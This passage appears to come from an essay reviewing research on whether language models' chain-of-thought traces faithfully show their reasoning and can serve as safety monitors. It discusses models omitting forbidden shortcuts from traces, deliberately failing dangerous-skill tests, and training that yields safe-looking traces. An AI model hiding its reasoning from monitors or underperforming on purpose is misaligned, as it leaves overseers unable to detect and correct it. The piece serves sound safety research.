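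A student who understood Weimar when she wrote her essay will still understand much of it next week, and a teacher can test her then. A model's general ability also lasts, because ordinary use doesn't change its parameters, and anyone can measure it by setting new problems. A trace is therefore less necessary than an essay for judging ability, but more necessary for judging a claim about one past decision. A student may remember abandoning the hyperinflation argument, but once a conversation is over, the model has no memory of why it refused the applicant. Unless someone saved the activations or can repeat the run, the text may be the only record of that decision.

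Models learned to write from human explanations, so they write fluent reasoning by default. That makes traces easier to read, but not more accurate. A student who hadn't understood something used to reveal it with a vague sentence or a step that didn't follow. A model can write a smooth account whether or not it uses that text to reach its answer, so fluency is much weaker evidence about a model's reasoning than about a student's. It still affects readers. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people who couldn't check the answers for themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one if they saw a trace or a summary than if they saw only the answer.

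### Four positions on reading traces

Barez and colleagues consider doctors, lawyers and engineers who treat a trace as the explanation of a decision. For a trace to serve as an explanation, they require that its steps be sound, that the conclusion depend on those steps, and that the trace include every relevant cause. They argue that traces often fail these requirements and are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for trustworthy interpretability.

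One of their examples is a silent correction. A model works out the longest side of a right-angled triangle as 16, when it should be 13. A few lines later it adds 13 to the other sides without mentioning the change, so the text doesn't show what produced the 13.

Barez and colleagues were responding to researchers' habit of presenting chain-of-thought as a way to make a system interpretable. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought, and about a quarter presented it this way, including 17 of the 27 papers on self-driving vehicles. GPT-4o agreed with their own reading on 83 of 100 papers, so the overall figure is approximate. They don't want people to stop using traces, which they think are useful for communication, but they want causal tests before anyone relies on traces as explanations.

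Korbak and colleagues call traces a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. They think a trace can be worth monitoring even if it doesn't represent the whole process. They recommend monitoring in addition to other safeguards, ideally ones that fail in different circumstances. They say a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety when the model doesn't need to write its reasoning down. They also decline to recommend that companies show raw traces to the public. Users could report problems, but companies embarrassed by the traces might train models to produce safe-looking ones, much as marking a reflective commentary encourages students to write the expected story.

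Kambhampati and colleagues object to the words "reasoning" and "thinking". They prefer "intermediate tokens", and say that any readable meaning in them may be accidental. Their main evidence comes from small transformers that learned to find paths through mazes. The training examples included a standard search program's log of the squares it considered, so the researchers could check every step of the logs the models wrote. The validity of a log was only loosely related to whether the path was correct. The researchers then trained other models on examples whose logs came from different mazes. These models found paths about as well as those trained on the right logs, and accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed right and wrong logs.

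The length of a log was also a poor sign of effort. When the start and the goal were in a space with no walls, a model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long logs and failed.

Kambhampati and colleagues advise checking the solution instead of looking for meaning in the intermediate tokens, though they concede that these tokens can have meaning. They exempt instructions that a model sends to other software, such as an order to a payment system, because those have to make sense outside the model.

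Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that writing a trace makes models more accurate, that the text "isn't necessarily faithful" to what happens inside the model, and that much of it isn't useful, so "you can actually take it out". On the last point, the magazine cites a 2025 study of models with downloadable weights, which found that 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. A substantial share of the steps did affect the answers, so Mitchell's third point doesn't apply to the whole trace.

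### Disagreements about facts and about purpose

Barez and colleagues hardly disagree with Korbak and colleagues about the facts, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-authored both papers. Both groups accept that traces leave out causes and sometimes expose misconduct. Suppose a model's traces disclose a forbidden shortcut 40% of the time when it takes one, and almost never mention one when it doesn't. Barez and colleagues would be right to say that the traces don't explain the model's behaviour, because most of those that should mention the shortcut omit it. Korbak and colleagues would also be right to want a monitor to read them, because it could catch 40% of the shortcuts, which might otherwise go unnoticed.

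Some of the apparent disagreement comes from different definitions of "faithful". Barez and colleagues apply the word only to traces that reflect the model's reasoning accurately and whose steps are sound. A trace that accurately shows a model relying on an arithmetic mistake is therefore unfaithful by their definition but faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's.

Kambhampati and colleagues do disagree with Korbak and colleagues about whether the meaning of the words in a large model's trace affects its answer. The maze results show that a model can learn to benefit from text that has nothing to do with its problem. Fine-tuning existing Llama and Qwen models on wrong reasoning paired with right answers gave a similar result. But in those experiments the training itself had broken the link between text and answer, so they don't show that the link is missing in a model that wasn't trained this way.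 When Lanham and colleagues changed a number in an ordinary model's trace, the model calculated with the new one, so the content of that step evidently mattered. The looser evidence from models trained on correct logs is harder to dismiss, because those models also reached right answers after invalid steps.

Their argument that "aha" can't mark a sudden realisation is weaker. They say a model has no internal state of the kind that changes when a person suddenly realises something. But Boppana and colleagues found a loose connection between such words and uncertainty in the activations, which is more than we would expect from imitation of human style.

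Whether to check solutions instead of traces depends on the claim being tested. Checking solutions suits mathematics, where a proof is right or wrong however the model found it. Kambhampati and colleagues extend this advice to safety and say that relying on intermediate tokens for monitoring in critical settings is unwise. But a model's answers alone can't show whether it failed a test of dangerous skills on purpose, and its trace might.

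How long traces will stay useful is also a question of fact, and evidence from 2026 supports the word "fragile" in Korbak and colleagues' title. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". When Astra appeared in September, its traces set off a public dispute, with signatories of the 2025 paper on both sides (TNW, 2026). Some reports suggested that OpenAI had deliberately given up visibility to gain capability, but the company had not confirmed this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory, said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" and blamed confused reporting.
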